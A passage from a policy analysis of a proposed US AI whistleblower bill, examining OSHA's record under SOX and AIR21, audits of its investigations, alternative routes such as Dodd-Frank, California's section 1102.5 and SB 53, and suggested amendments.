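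Whether a settlement counts as a win depends on its terms. The same auditors looked at a year of settlements under SOX, a trucking law and the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Only 41 of the 332 settlements gave the worker the job back, and 76 provided neither money nor reinstatement, though some of those workers may have had their records cleared. The average payment was $265,000 under SOX, with a range of $14,000 to $1.9 million, and $4,800 under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. An AI researcher's pay is closer to a finance executive's than to a warehouse worker's, so her settlement would probably be closer to the SOX ones.

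OSHA's investigators may have had little to do with most SOX settlements. OSHA classed 124 of the 156 as "settled other", which, according to Safety News Alert, means the case settled after referral to another authority. Employers may also settle claims they think are worthless, to avoid publicity or legal bills. Moberly asked the department for the settlement amounts, which would have helped separate real wins from nuisance payments, but had not received them when he published.

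The merit figure leaves out strong cases that settle. National Law Review describes merit decisions as the cases OSHA sends to a judge after the parties fail to reach an agreement. By then the employer has seen the evidence against it, and a company that expects to lose has a strong reason to settle.

### The 2010 audit and the changes that followed

*Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, covered 1,602 investigations that OSHA decided in the year to October 2009. OSHA found merit in 34 of the complaints, or 2 percent. Another 21 percent settled, and OSHA dismissed the remaining 77 percent or the workers withdrew them.

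The auditors picked four of OSHA's ten regions and randomly sampled 159 cases that had no merit finding. They checked each file against eight steps from OSHA's manual and estimated that 80 percent of investigations had missed at least one applicable step, with a margin of error from 72 to 87 percent.

Some of the missing steps matter more than others. In 46 percent of cases the investigator did everything by telephone or email, which OSHA blamed on backlogs and travel distances. If that were not counted as a missing step, the overall figure would have been 74 percent. The more serious gaps concerned the worker's side of the story. Investigators had not asked the worker for witnesses in 44 percent of cases, and in 37 percent they had not tried to interview all the relevant witnesses the worker named. In 38 percent they had not given the worker an adequate chance to answer the employer's defense,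 and in 23 percent they had held no formal interview with the worker.

The auditors did not test whether OSHA had reached the right result in these cases. They also read all 13 merit files from the four regions, but made no general estimate from so few. The audit therefore doesn't show whether workers who won had better investigations than those who lost.

A later report on AIR21 by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2011) found that OSHA had not properly documented why the law covered the employer or what protected act the worker had done, and had dismissed one complaint without investigating it.

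OSHA accepted the 2010 recommendations. It made the whistleblower program a separate unit that reported directly to the agency's head, and it issued a new manual in 2011 (Moberly 2012, *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*). The manual instructed investigators to try to interview every complainant, and it explained the contributing-factor test correctly. The general chapter of the 2003 manual had described the tougher test from the Occupational Safety and Health Act, so investigators could easily have applied the wrong test to SOX workers. Congress gave OSHA money for 25 more investigators, but by September 2010 the regions had added or planned only 16.

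The result looked far better five years later, when the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015) found that 24 of 132 sampled reviews, or 18 percent, had missed an essential step.

The drop from 80 to 18 percent overstates the improvement. The 2015 auditors used a shorter, easier list of seven steps. It required only contact with the worker, while the earlier list required a formal interview and a signed or recorded statement, and it did not require face-to-face work. The sample also included many complaints that ended early. Contact with the employer was a relevant step in only 60 of the 132. In the 33 cases where witnesses were relevant, investigators fell short in 7, or 21 percent.

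OSHA had also not fully carried out some of its promises. It wrote a checklist for supervisors, but regional staff did not use it because they thought it was optional. It designed two measures of investigation quality but never used them. The inspector general's later audit of the San Francisco region suggests that the improvement did not reach every office.

### Why the first SOX complaints failed

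Moberly, then a law professor at the University of Nebraska, wanted to know why a law scholars had praised so highly was producing so few wins. He used a freedom of information request to get OSHA's decision letters on complaints filed from August 2002 to July 2005, and added the ALJ rulings published up to June 2006. He and his students coded the reasons in more than 700 decisions. By contrast, most studies of employment cases rely on published rulings, which are a small and unrepresentative share of cases.

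Of 491 complainants at OSHA, 13 won, 348 lost, 57 settled, 72 withdrew and one went to arbitration. Moberly reported the win rate as 3.6 percent, which is 13 of the 361 cases that OSHA decided. Workers won 6 of the 93 cases that ALJs decided, or 6.5 percent. The table shows the main reasons OSHA and the ALJs gave when the employer won. One decision could give several reasons.

| Reason the worker lost | OSHA (324 cases) | ALJs (83 cases) |
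|---|---|---|
| The complaint was late | 19% | 34% |
| The law did not cover the employer | 15% | 29% |
| The law did not protect that kind of report | 18% | 24% |
| The worker's belief was not reasonable | 6% | 14% |
| The report did not contribute to the employer's act | 35% | 22% |
| The employer proved it would have acted anyway | 12% | 14% |

In two-thirds of the cases that workers lost at OSHA, and 95 percent of those they lost before ALJs, the decision was based at least partly on a legal requirement, such as the filing deadline or the kind of report the law protects. ALJs held a hearing in 26 of the 93 cases they decided. Many workers never got a ruling based on why their employer had dismissed them.

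Some of these legal readings were very strict. In one case, the two sides had agreed during settlement talks that the worker would delay filing and the employer would not object, but an ALJ still rejected the complaint as late. In another, a gas company employee reported accounting errors that the ALJ accepted were real, but she lost because she had not tied them to fraud on the shareholders.

Moberly's second finding concerned cases that met every other legal requirement, so that only causation was in dispute. OSHA decided 121 such cases, and workers won 13, or 10.7 percent. In 84 of them, OSHA found that the worker had failed the contributing-factor test, although that test is supposed to be easy to meet. In the other 37, the employer had to prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, and OSHA accepted the proof in 24.

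ALJs decided nine cases on cause alone, and workers won five. That is a much better rate, but nine cases are too few to show much, and workers who continue to a hearing may have stronger cases than most. OSHA's letters are better evidence of a problem. When workers lost on cause, OSHA cited their bad behavior in 48 percent of cases and poor performance in 44 percent. It mentioned the timing of the dismissal in only 6 percent, and whether the employer had followed its normal procedures in 4 percent, though these facts usually help workers. OSHA seems to have heard mostly the employer's side, which fits what the auditors later found.

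Workers' win rate then fell. From fiscal 2006 to 2008, employers won 488 SOX decisions in a row at OSHA. By the end of 2011, according to Moberly's later article, workers had won 1.8 percent of the 1,260 cases OSHA had decided since 2002. No later researcher appears to have coded the reasons again. According to the federal data catalog's entry for *OSHA Whistleblower*, OSHA releases only totals for each statute, partly because of the Privacy Act. To learn why OSHA dismissed 466 SOX cases from 2018 to 2023, a researcher would have to request the letters, as Moberly did.

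### Weak complaints, weak investigations or strong cases that left

Employers' lawyers mostly attribute complainants' losses to weak complaints. Michael Delikat, a defense lawyer at Orrick, told Treasury & Risk (2007) that many self-described whistleblowers were disgruntled or dismissed workers out to make trouble, and that others complained about things SOX did not cover. He also called the cases that reach OSHA "just the tip of the iceberg", because companies resolve many more before anyone files. If so, the filed complaints are weaker on average than the disputes as a whole.

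Workers' advocates blame the government for the low success rate. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that the Labor Department had upheld 25 SOX claims and rejected 1,066 by June 2010, and that advocates thought the bureaucracy had gutted the law. After the 2010 audit, *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program*, by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which represents government whistleblowers, attributed the low rate to "shoddy investigations" and called for moving the program out of OSHA.

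OSHA's investigations improved, though by less than the 2015 audit indicated. If the advocates' explanation were right, merit findings should have increased, but the merit rate fell. OSHA found merit in 2 percent of the cases in the 2010 audit and 2 percent of all cases in fiscal 2014, when there were 64 such findings. In 2023 there were 23, or 0.6 percent.

Strict legal readings cannot fully explain the results either, because the law became more favorable to workers. In 2010 Congress gave SOX workers more time to file and made clear that the law covers private subsidiaries of public companies. In 2011 the ARB, with new members, dropped its rule that a worker's report had to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed kinds of fraud. The next table leaves out withdrawals and kick-outs so that the SOX periods can be compared. The second period includes the first.

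| SOX complaints at OSHA | Merit, as a share of merit and dismissed | Merit or settled, as a share of merit, dismissed and settled |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 2002 to mid-2005 | 3.6% | 16.7% |
| Decided or settled 2002 to 2011 | 1.8% | about 21.6% |
| Fiscal 2018 to 2023 | 1.9% | 26.1% |

The merit rate halved while the share of workers who got something rose by more than half. The most likely reason is that employers now settle cases they might once have fought. The broader law makes employers more likely to lose, and lawyers on both sides know better than they did in 2003 what a claim is worth. But some of the extra settlements may be small payments for weak claims.

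The merit rate also fell under AIR21, which is another reason to doubt that the decline is peculiar to SOX. Airline workers never had to show fraud on shareholders. They won 9.8 percent of the cases OSHA decided in fiscal 2003 to 2005 and 3.8 percent from 2018 to 2023.

AIR21 also helps test whether the kick-out takes good cases away from OSHA, because it has the same burden of proof as SOX but doesn't let workers move their cases to federal court. If OSHA had found merit in SOX cases as often as in AIR21 cases, it would have made about 22 merit findings instead of 9. The kick-out would explain the whole gap if 13 of the 89 SOX workers who used it would otherwise have won at OSHA. That is about one in seven, which is plausible because workers who pay for a federal lawsuit usually think they have a good case. But the kick-out can't explain why OSHA finds merit in under 3 percent of AIR21 cases.

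Employers' explanation is that complainants lose mainly because their claims are frivolous. Moberly tested this by asking whether dismissals on legal grounds became rarer as workers and their lawyers learned where the limits were. They did not, and he took this as a sign that frivolous claims were not the main problem. The test is weaker than it looks, because most people file only one whistleblower complaint in their lives. A worker fired in 2005 had learned nothing from the worker who lost in 2003. ALJs were also reading the law more narrowly during those years, so the limits were changing.

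A comparison with discrimination law supports the employers more. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) found for the worker in 6.0 percent of the race discrimination cases and 14.1 percent of the sexual harassment cases it decided in fiscal 2003 to 2005. Filing with the EEOC or the Labor Department is free and needs no lawyer, so both agencies receive many complaints that a lawyer would have turned down. The 3.6 percent rate for SOX complaints was lower than both EEOC rates, but not ten times lower.

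Weak complaints probably account for a large share of dismissals, and settlements are much of the reason merit findings are so rare. Some workers lost cases they should have won because of poor investigation and strict readings of the law, particularly in the early years, but the public data don't show how many. For someone planning a case, the dismissal rate is more useful than the merit rate. Between 2018 and 2023, OSHA dismissed 58 percent of SOX complaints, or 65 percent excluding those moved to federal court.

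### Which causes would follow an AI worker

The filing deadline would hurt complainants more under the AI bill than it now does under SOX. In Moberly's study, 13 of the 28 workers who lost before an ALJ for lateness had filed between 90 and 180 days after the employer's act. Congress's 2010 amendment, which extended the SOX deadline to 180 days, would have made those claims timely, but the AI bill returns to 90 days.

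Disputes over who is covered should be much rarer under the AI bill than under SOX, because the bill applies to both private and public companies. Nearly two-thirds of OSHA's rulings that SOX did not cover the employer involved privately held companies. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill could still miss researchers at outside organizations that test a laboratory's models under an unpaid partnership. These researchers work for the testing organization, so the laboratory could argue that it was never their employer.

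Gitau and colleagues note that Senators Leahy and Grassley, who wrote SOX's whistleblower section, protested in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 SOX cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. In Moberly's data, subsidiaries seem to have been a smaller part of the problem at first, accounting for about 5 of the 50 early cases in which OSHA found the employer was not covered, and 10 of 24 before ALJs. But the ARB's stricter rulings came later, and Grassley had reason to draft his AI bill broadly.

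The bill's main weakness is its definition of a protected report. Workers who described general wrongdoing did badly under SOX. In 45 of the 57 OSHA cases that failed because the report wasn't protected, and that recorded what the worker had reported, the worker had raised at least one thing that was neither on the law's list nor fraud of any kind. The equivalent for AI is probably a breach of state law, because the bill's first limb covers only federal law. A researcher who reports that her company has broken California's or New York's rules on AI safety would have to show that the breach was also a danger to which the company had failed to respond.

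Gitau and colleagues expect the words "failure to appropriately respond" to take years of case law to settle, and the history of SOX gives a rough idea of how many. The ARB adopted its narrow reading of protected reports in 2006, four years after Congress passed the law, and dropped it in 2011. The change did not help workers who had lost in between. The ARB's membership also mattered. Whistleblowers won 8 of the 41 cases it decided on the merits in 2009, and 6 of 16 in a six-month period of 2010 after four new members had joined. The appointees in office when the first AI appeals arrive could shape the law for a decade, although federal judges no longer have to defer to their reading.

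In the version of the researcher's case with poor reviews, the company would rely on the kind of evidence about cause that OSHA cited most often against early SOX workers. In the version with good reviews, her best evidence is that the company dismissed her nine days after her report, a kind of fact that OSHA's early letters seldom mentioned. In her first interview, she should give the dates, the names of witnesses and what each of them saw, and examples of how the company treated colleagues in the same position, without waiting for the investigator to ask.

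If she does that and her evidence is good, a merit finding is still not the most likely outcome. Her company would have money and a strong dislike of publicity, and after 180 days it might have to hand over its internal messages in court. SOX employers in a similar position usually settled or ended up in federal court, and OSHA would record her case under one of those outcomes.

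## Other ways to enforce the same right, and repairs to this one

A worker who expects to end up in court might reasonably object to having to file with the Labor Department first. Congress has let other whistleblowers go straight to court, and California already lets some AI workers do so.

### Going straight to federal court

Under Dodd-Frank's retaliation clause, a worker who reports securities violations can sue as soon as her employer retaliates. With such a claim, the researcher could file on 4 March 2027, the day after her dismissal, and her lawyer could demand the managers' messages by summer. Under the bill, she could not sue before 31 August, even if she complained to OSHA on the day she lost her job.

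Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation clause protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, which owns data centers, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him. He had not told the SEC, and he missed SOX's 180-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. A worker who has told both the SEC and her boss can sue even if the company knew only about the internal report.

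Securities fraud law also applies to private companies that raise money from investors. To have a Dodd-Frank claim, a researcher who thinks her laboratory misled investors about safety would need to write to the SEC before the company retaliates. She would have no such claim over a danger the company had not hidden from investors.

Even with the right kind of report, she would give up some of the bill's advantages. Dodd-Frank's retaliation clause does not include AIR21's contributing-factor test, and it does not reliably keep a case out of arbitration. The Second Circuit threw out Erin Daly's SOX claim against Citigroup and, in the same decision, sent her Dodd-Frank claim to an arbitrator.

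The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the government, also allows a direct suit, with double back pay and three years to file. It doesn't require a report to any agency. A researcher would probably have a claim if she objected internally that her company had falsely certified to the Pentagon that it had run safety tests. She would not have a claim if she objected that the model was dangerous but nobody had lied to the government about it. Some courts also apply the but-for test to these claims.

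The federal law for contractors' employees, 41 U.S.C. 4712, comes closer to the bill's aim. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so it may already cover some staff at laboratories with government contracts. A worker has three years to complain to the contracting agency's inspector general, and can sue if the agency denies relief or issues no order within 210 days. The contributing-factor test applies both at the agency and in court. A similar law covers defense contractors' employees. Gitau and colleagues cite section 4712 as a model for protecting outside testers, and it is also a useful model for the bill's procedure.

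Regulators can also enforce whistleblowers' rights, without waiting for anyone to be dismissed. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits imposing agreements that impede people from going to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. They want an equivalent rule for AI, because a nondisclosure agreement can frighten workers into silence even when no court would enforce it. Such a rule would need a regulator willing to bring cases, and the bill does not name one.

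### What California already offers

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. A worker can sue in state court without first complaining to an agency, and normally has three years to do so. The worker and the employer have the same burdens of proof as under AIR21, and in California those burdens clearly apply in court. A worker who wins can recover lawyers' fees.

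Section 1102.5 does not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the law concerns models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading control. The Institute for Law & AI criticized an earlier draft for leaving out cases such as a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives,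 and the enacted list leaves them out too.

SB 53 also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher probably qualifies if she tests models for security flaws, but probably not if she trains models and noticed the flaw by chance. Independent contractors are not covered.

For workers who qualify, SB 53's enforcement clause is stronger than the bill's. They can sue immediately, with the same burden on the employer as under section 1102.5, and recover lawyers' fees if they win. They can also ask for a temporary order while the case is pending, and the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. By contrast, ExxonMobil's scientists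 had an OSHA order based on the same reasonable-cause standard, but no court would enforce it. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how readily judges will grant these orders.

Workers elsewhere depend on their own state's law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to the usual rule that workers are protected only if they report a legal violation. Illinois is another exception because its whistleblower statute covers good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger.

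### Bringing a state claim beside the federal one

Unlike SOX and Dodd-Frank, the bill has no clause preserving workers' rights under state law. An employer could argue that a worker with the federal claim therefore loses her state claims, but that argument would probably fail.

The Supreme Court let a nuclear whistleblower sue under state law in *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, had reported uranium contamination, and GE removed her from her job. The Labor Department dismissed her complaint under the federal nuclear whistleblower law because she had filed it too late. She then sued for emotional distress under state law. The Court unanimously rejected GE's argument that the federal procedure, with its short deadline and limited remedies, left no room for a state suit, although the nuclear law at the time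 had no clause preserving state remedies. In 2017 the Eighth Circuit similarly let a flight paramedic bring a state whistleblower claim, and overruled an earlier decision that had relied partly on AIR21 to block such suits.

The researcher could therefore pursue both claims. She could not collect the same lost pay twice, but one claim could succeed even if the other failed, as Sanford Wadler's case against Bio-Rad showed.

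The two claims can also interfere with each other. An auditor at Alaska Airlines complained under AIR21 that the company had retaliated against him for reporting safety problems. OSHA found no connection between his reports and the loss of his job, and he did not ask for a hearing. When he sued under California law, the airline argued that OSHA's finding had settled the question. The California Supreme Court agreed in *Murray v. Alaska Airlines* (2010), which is unrelated to Trevor Murray's case against UBS, even though there had been no hearing.

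The bill uses the same AIR21 procedure, so a California worker who ignores an unfavorable letter from OSHA could lose her state claim along with the federal one. Filing an objection within 30 days prevents this. A worker who has a good claim under section 1102.5 but missed the federal deadline is better off suing in state court without filing an OSHA complaint.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a much broader AI law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under its whistleblower section, a worker would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue after 180 days, on the same conditions as in the bill. The draft also copies the bill's jury right, time limits, double back pay and arbitration ban.

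The draft copies the bill's defects too. It sets no deadline for the complaint, so AIR21's 90 days would apply, and it uses AIR21's burdens of proof only for the complaint at the department. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists what a worker could win under the section but leaves out the Labor Department complaint, so a worker who relied on the summary could easily miss the deadline.

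The draft would change the state route more. For three years, it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three state laws on frontier developers. SB 53 is an obvious target, though a worker could argue that its retaliation clause regulates employment, not model development. The draft exempts generally applicable laws, so Section 1102.5 would survive, as would the common-law claim that saved most of Wadler's award.

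The threat to state law has since receded. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the framework into the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it among three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on 4 December, none of which would override stronger state laws. It is unclear whether the revised version keeps the whistleblower section.

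### What the agency step is worth

The table compares the bill with the laws that let a worker sue at once.

| | Time to make the first claim | Earliest lawsuit | Covers a danger that breaks no law | Test of cause in court | Back pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill | 90 days | After 180 days | Yes, if the company failed to respond | Uncertain | Double |
| Dodd-Frank | At least 3 years | At once | No | No contributing-factor clause | Double |
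| False Claims Act | 3 years | At once | No | But-for, in some courts | Double |
| Labor Code 1102.5 | 3 years | At once | No | Contributing factor | Single |
| SB 53 | Probably 3 years | At once | Only a catastrophic one | Contributing factor | Single |

Filing an OSHA complaint is free, and the worker does not need a lawyer. This matters less to a senior researcher than to most whistleblowers, because a lawyer who works for a share of the award has good reason to take a $2.8 million claim but might turn down a $43,000 one. The AI industry also employs contractors who label data and rate answers for modest pay, and for them the agency may be the only affordable forum.

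The agency step can also lead to an early settlement, though few SOX settlements come through OSHA's process. The prospect of a public lawsuit probably pushes companies to settle more than the investigation does.

OSHA's screening of complaints is a more substantial benefit. In fiscal 2025 OSHA opened cases on fewer than a quarter of the complaints it received, so most of the employers never had to hire a lawyer. If workers could only sue directly, a judge would have to dispose of the weak claims, and the company would have to pay for the motion. But audits of OSHA's investigations suggest that the screening also stops some good claims. AI cases would add little work for the courts. OSHA closed 21 AMLA cases in three years. If an AI law produced as many and every worker sued, there would be seven lawsuits a year across 94 federal districts.

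Neither OSHA nor the federal courts have much expertise in machine learning. In court, each side can hire expert witnesses. The bill would make a losing company pay for the worker's experts, but she or her lawyer would have to cover the cost up front. A court complaint is normally public on the day she files it, which could alert attackers to a security flaw, while OSHA does not publish complaints under investigation. Once a case is under way, courts protect secrets better than OSHA does, because a judge can seal documents and punish a lawyer who leaks them.

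Despite these benefits, the worker faces a 90-day deadline and a 180-day wait, and any mistake in her complaint can limit her later lawsuit. The court also starts the case afresh and does not use the investigation. Most claimants do not have to sue in the end, since only about one in nine SOX complainants left OSHA for federal court. But a worker whose employer refuses to settle needs a hearing somewhere, and without subpoenas OSHA may not add much to her evidence while she waits.

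Making the agency step optional would keep most of its benefits. Workers who need a free investigation could still have one, and workers with a lawyer and good evidence could go straight to court.

### Repairs to the bill

Six changes would address the main defects in this route. Gitau and colleagues propose enforceable interim reinstatement and a narrow version of direct suit. The other four are inferences from older statutes and the Labor Department's record.

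Congress could fix the burden of proof with one sentence applying AIR21's burdens to the lawsuit as well as the complaint. SOX and the contractor law have similar sentences. The change would matter most to workers with poor reviews. It would cost the government nothing, and employers would lose only an argument that Congress probably never meant to give them. The same amendment could add SOX's words "de novo" so that a company could not use an unfinished agency case to limit the trial. Both changes also belong in the Great American AI Act's whistleblower section.

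Extending the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days would take only one more line in the bill. Congress made the same change to SOX in 2010. The researcher would have until 30 August 2027 instead of 1 June. Gitau and colleagues treat the bill's six-year limit on lawsuits as good practice but do not mention the 90-day deadline, which shows how easily a worker could overlook it. With a longer deadline, OSHA would receive somewhat more complaints, and employers would wait three more months to know whether they faced one. The wait for court would be no shorter, so if the researcher filed on the last day, she could not sue until late February 2028, almost a year after her dismissal.

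Congress could shorten the 180-day wait before a worker can move a complaint to federal court. If it cut the wait to 90 days, a researcher who filed on 3 March could sue from 2 June, and OSHA would still have a month more than AIR21 allows for an investigation. The change would waste some work, because investigators would sometimes lose a case halfway through. This would not happen often if workers left at the SOX rate of one in nine, though a shorter wait would tempt more of them to leave. Congress could instead let workers sue once they receive OSHA's findings, as it did for people who report breaches of the Affordable Care Act's insurance rules. That would help fewer people, since OSHA's open cases were already 151 days old on average in 2025.

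Letting workers sue directly would remove the wait altogether. Gitau and colleagues would allow this for outsiders who test a company's models under a written agreement, when the Labor Department route "is not appropriate" for them. But a company could spend months arguing that the route was appropriate. It would be simpler to let every covered worker choose either route, but not pursue both at once. The problem in Somers would not recur, because the bill protects a covered individual whether she reported to a regulator or to her supervisor. The main harm would be to the Labor Department's program, because workers with lawyers would take the strongest cases to court and OSHA's already low success rate would drop further. A worker who sued without a lawyer might also lose on a technical point that an investigator would have helped her correct.

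SB 53 is a better model for interim reinstatement than the injunction Gitau and colleagues propose, which only the government could seek, because SB 53 lets workers ask a judge themselves. Congress should also make OSHA's preliminary orders enforceable, for workers who cannot afford to seek an injunction.

This is the most expensive repair for employers. If the researcher went back on the payroll at $300,000 a year in cash and lost before an ALJ 14 months later, her company would have paid her $350,000 and would probably not get it back. The company would also object to restoring her access to its models. Mining companies with a similar objection often agree to pay the miner but keep him off the site until the case ends. A judge could allow the same arrangement for an AI researcher, but she would then be unable to do the work that keeps her employable.

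Specialist staff would help OSHA judge whether a worker could reasonably believe that their company had failed to respond to a danger. Because few AI cases are likely, borrowing specialists makes more sense than hiring them. The Great American AI Act draft would let the Secretary of Labor appoint up to 20 AI experts for research on the labor market. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, pay technical staff above the normal federal scale. Congress could let OSHA investigators consult either group.

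The Institute for Law & AI also wants a hotline or government office to receive reports of AI risks. Staff there could confirm to OSHA when the worker reported and what the report covered, so she would not need to put the technical details in a complaint that goes to everyone it names. Experts borrowed from the center could have a conflict of interest, since they depend on the laboratories' cooperation for much of their testing. The worker should therefore see any technical advice an investigator receives and have a chance to answer it before OSHA decides.
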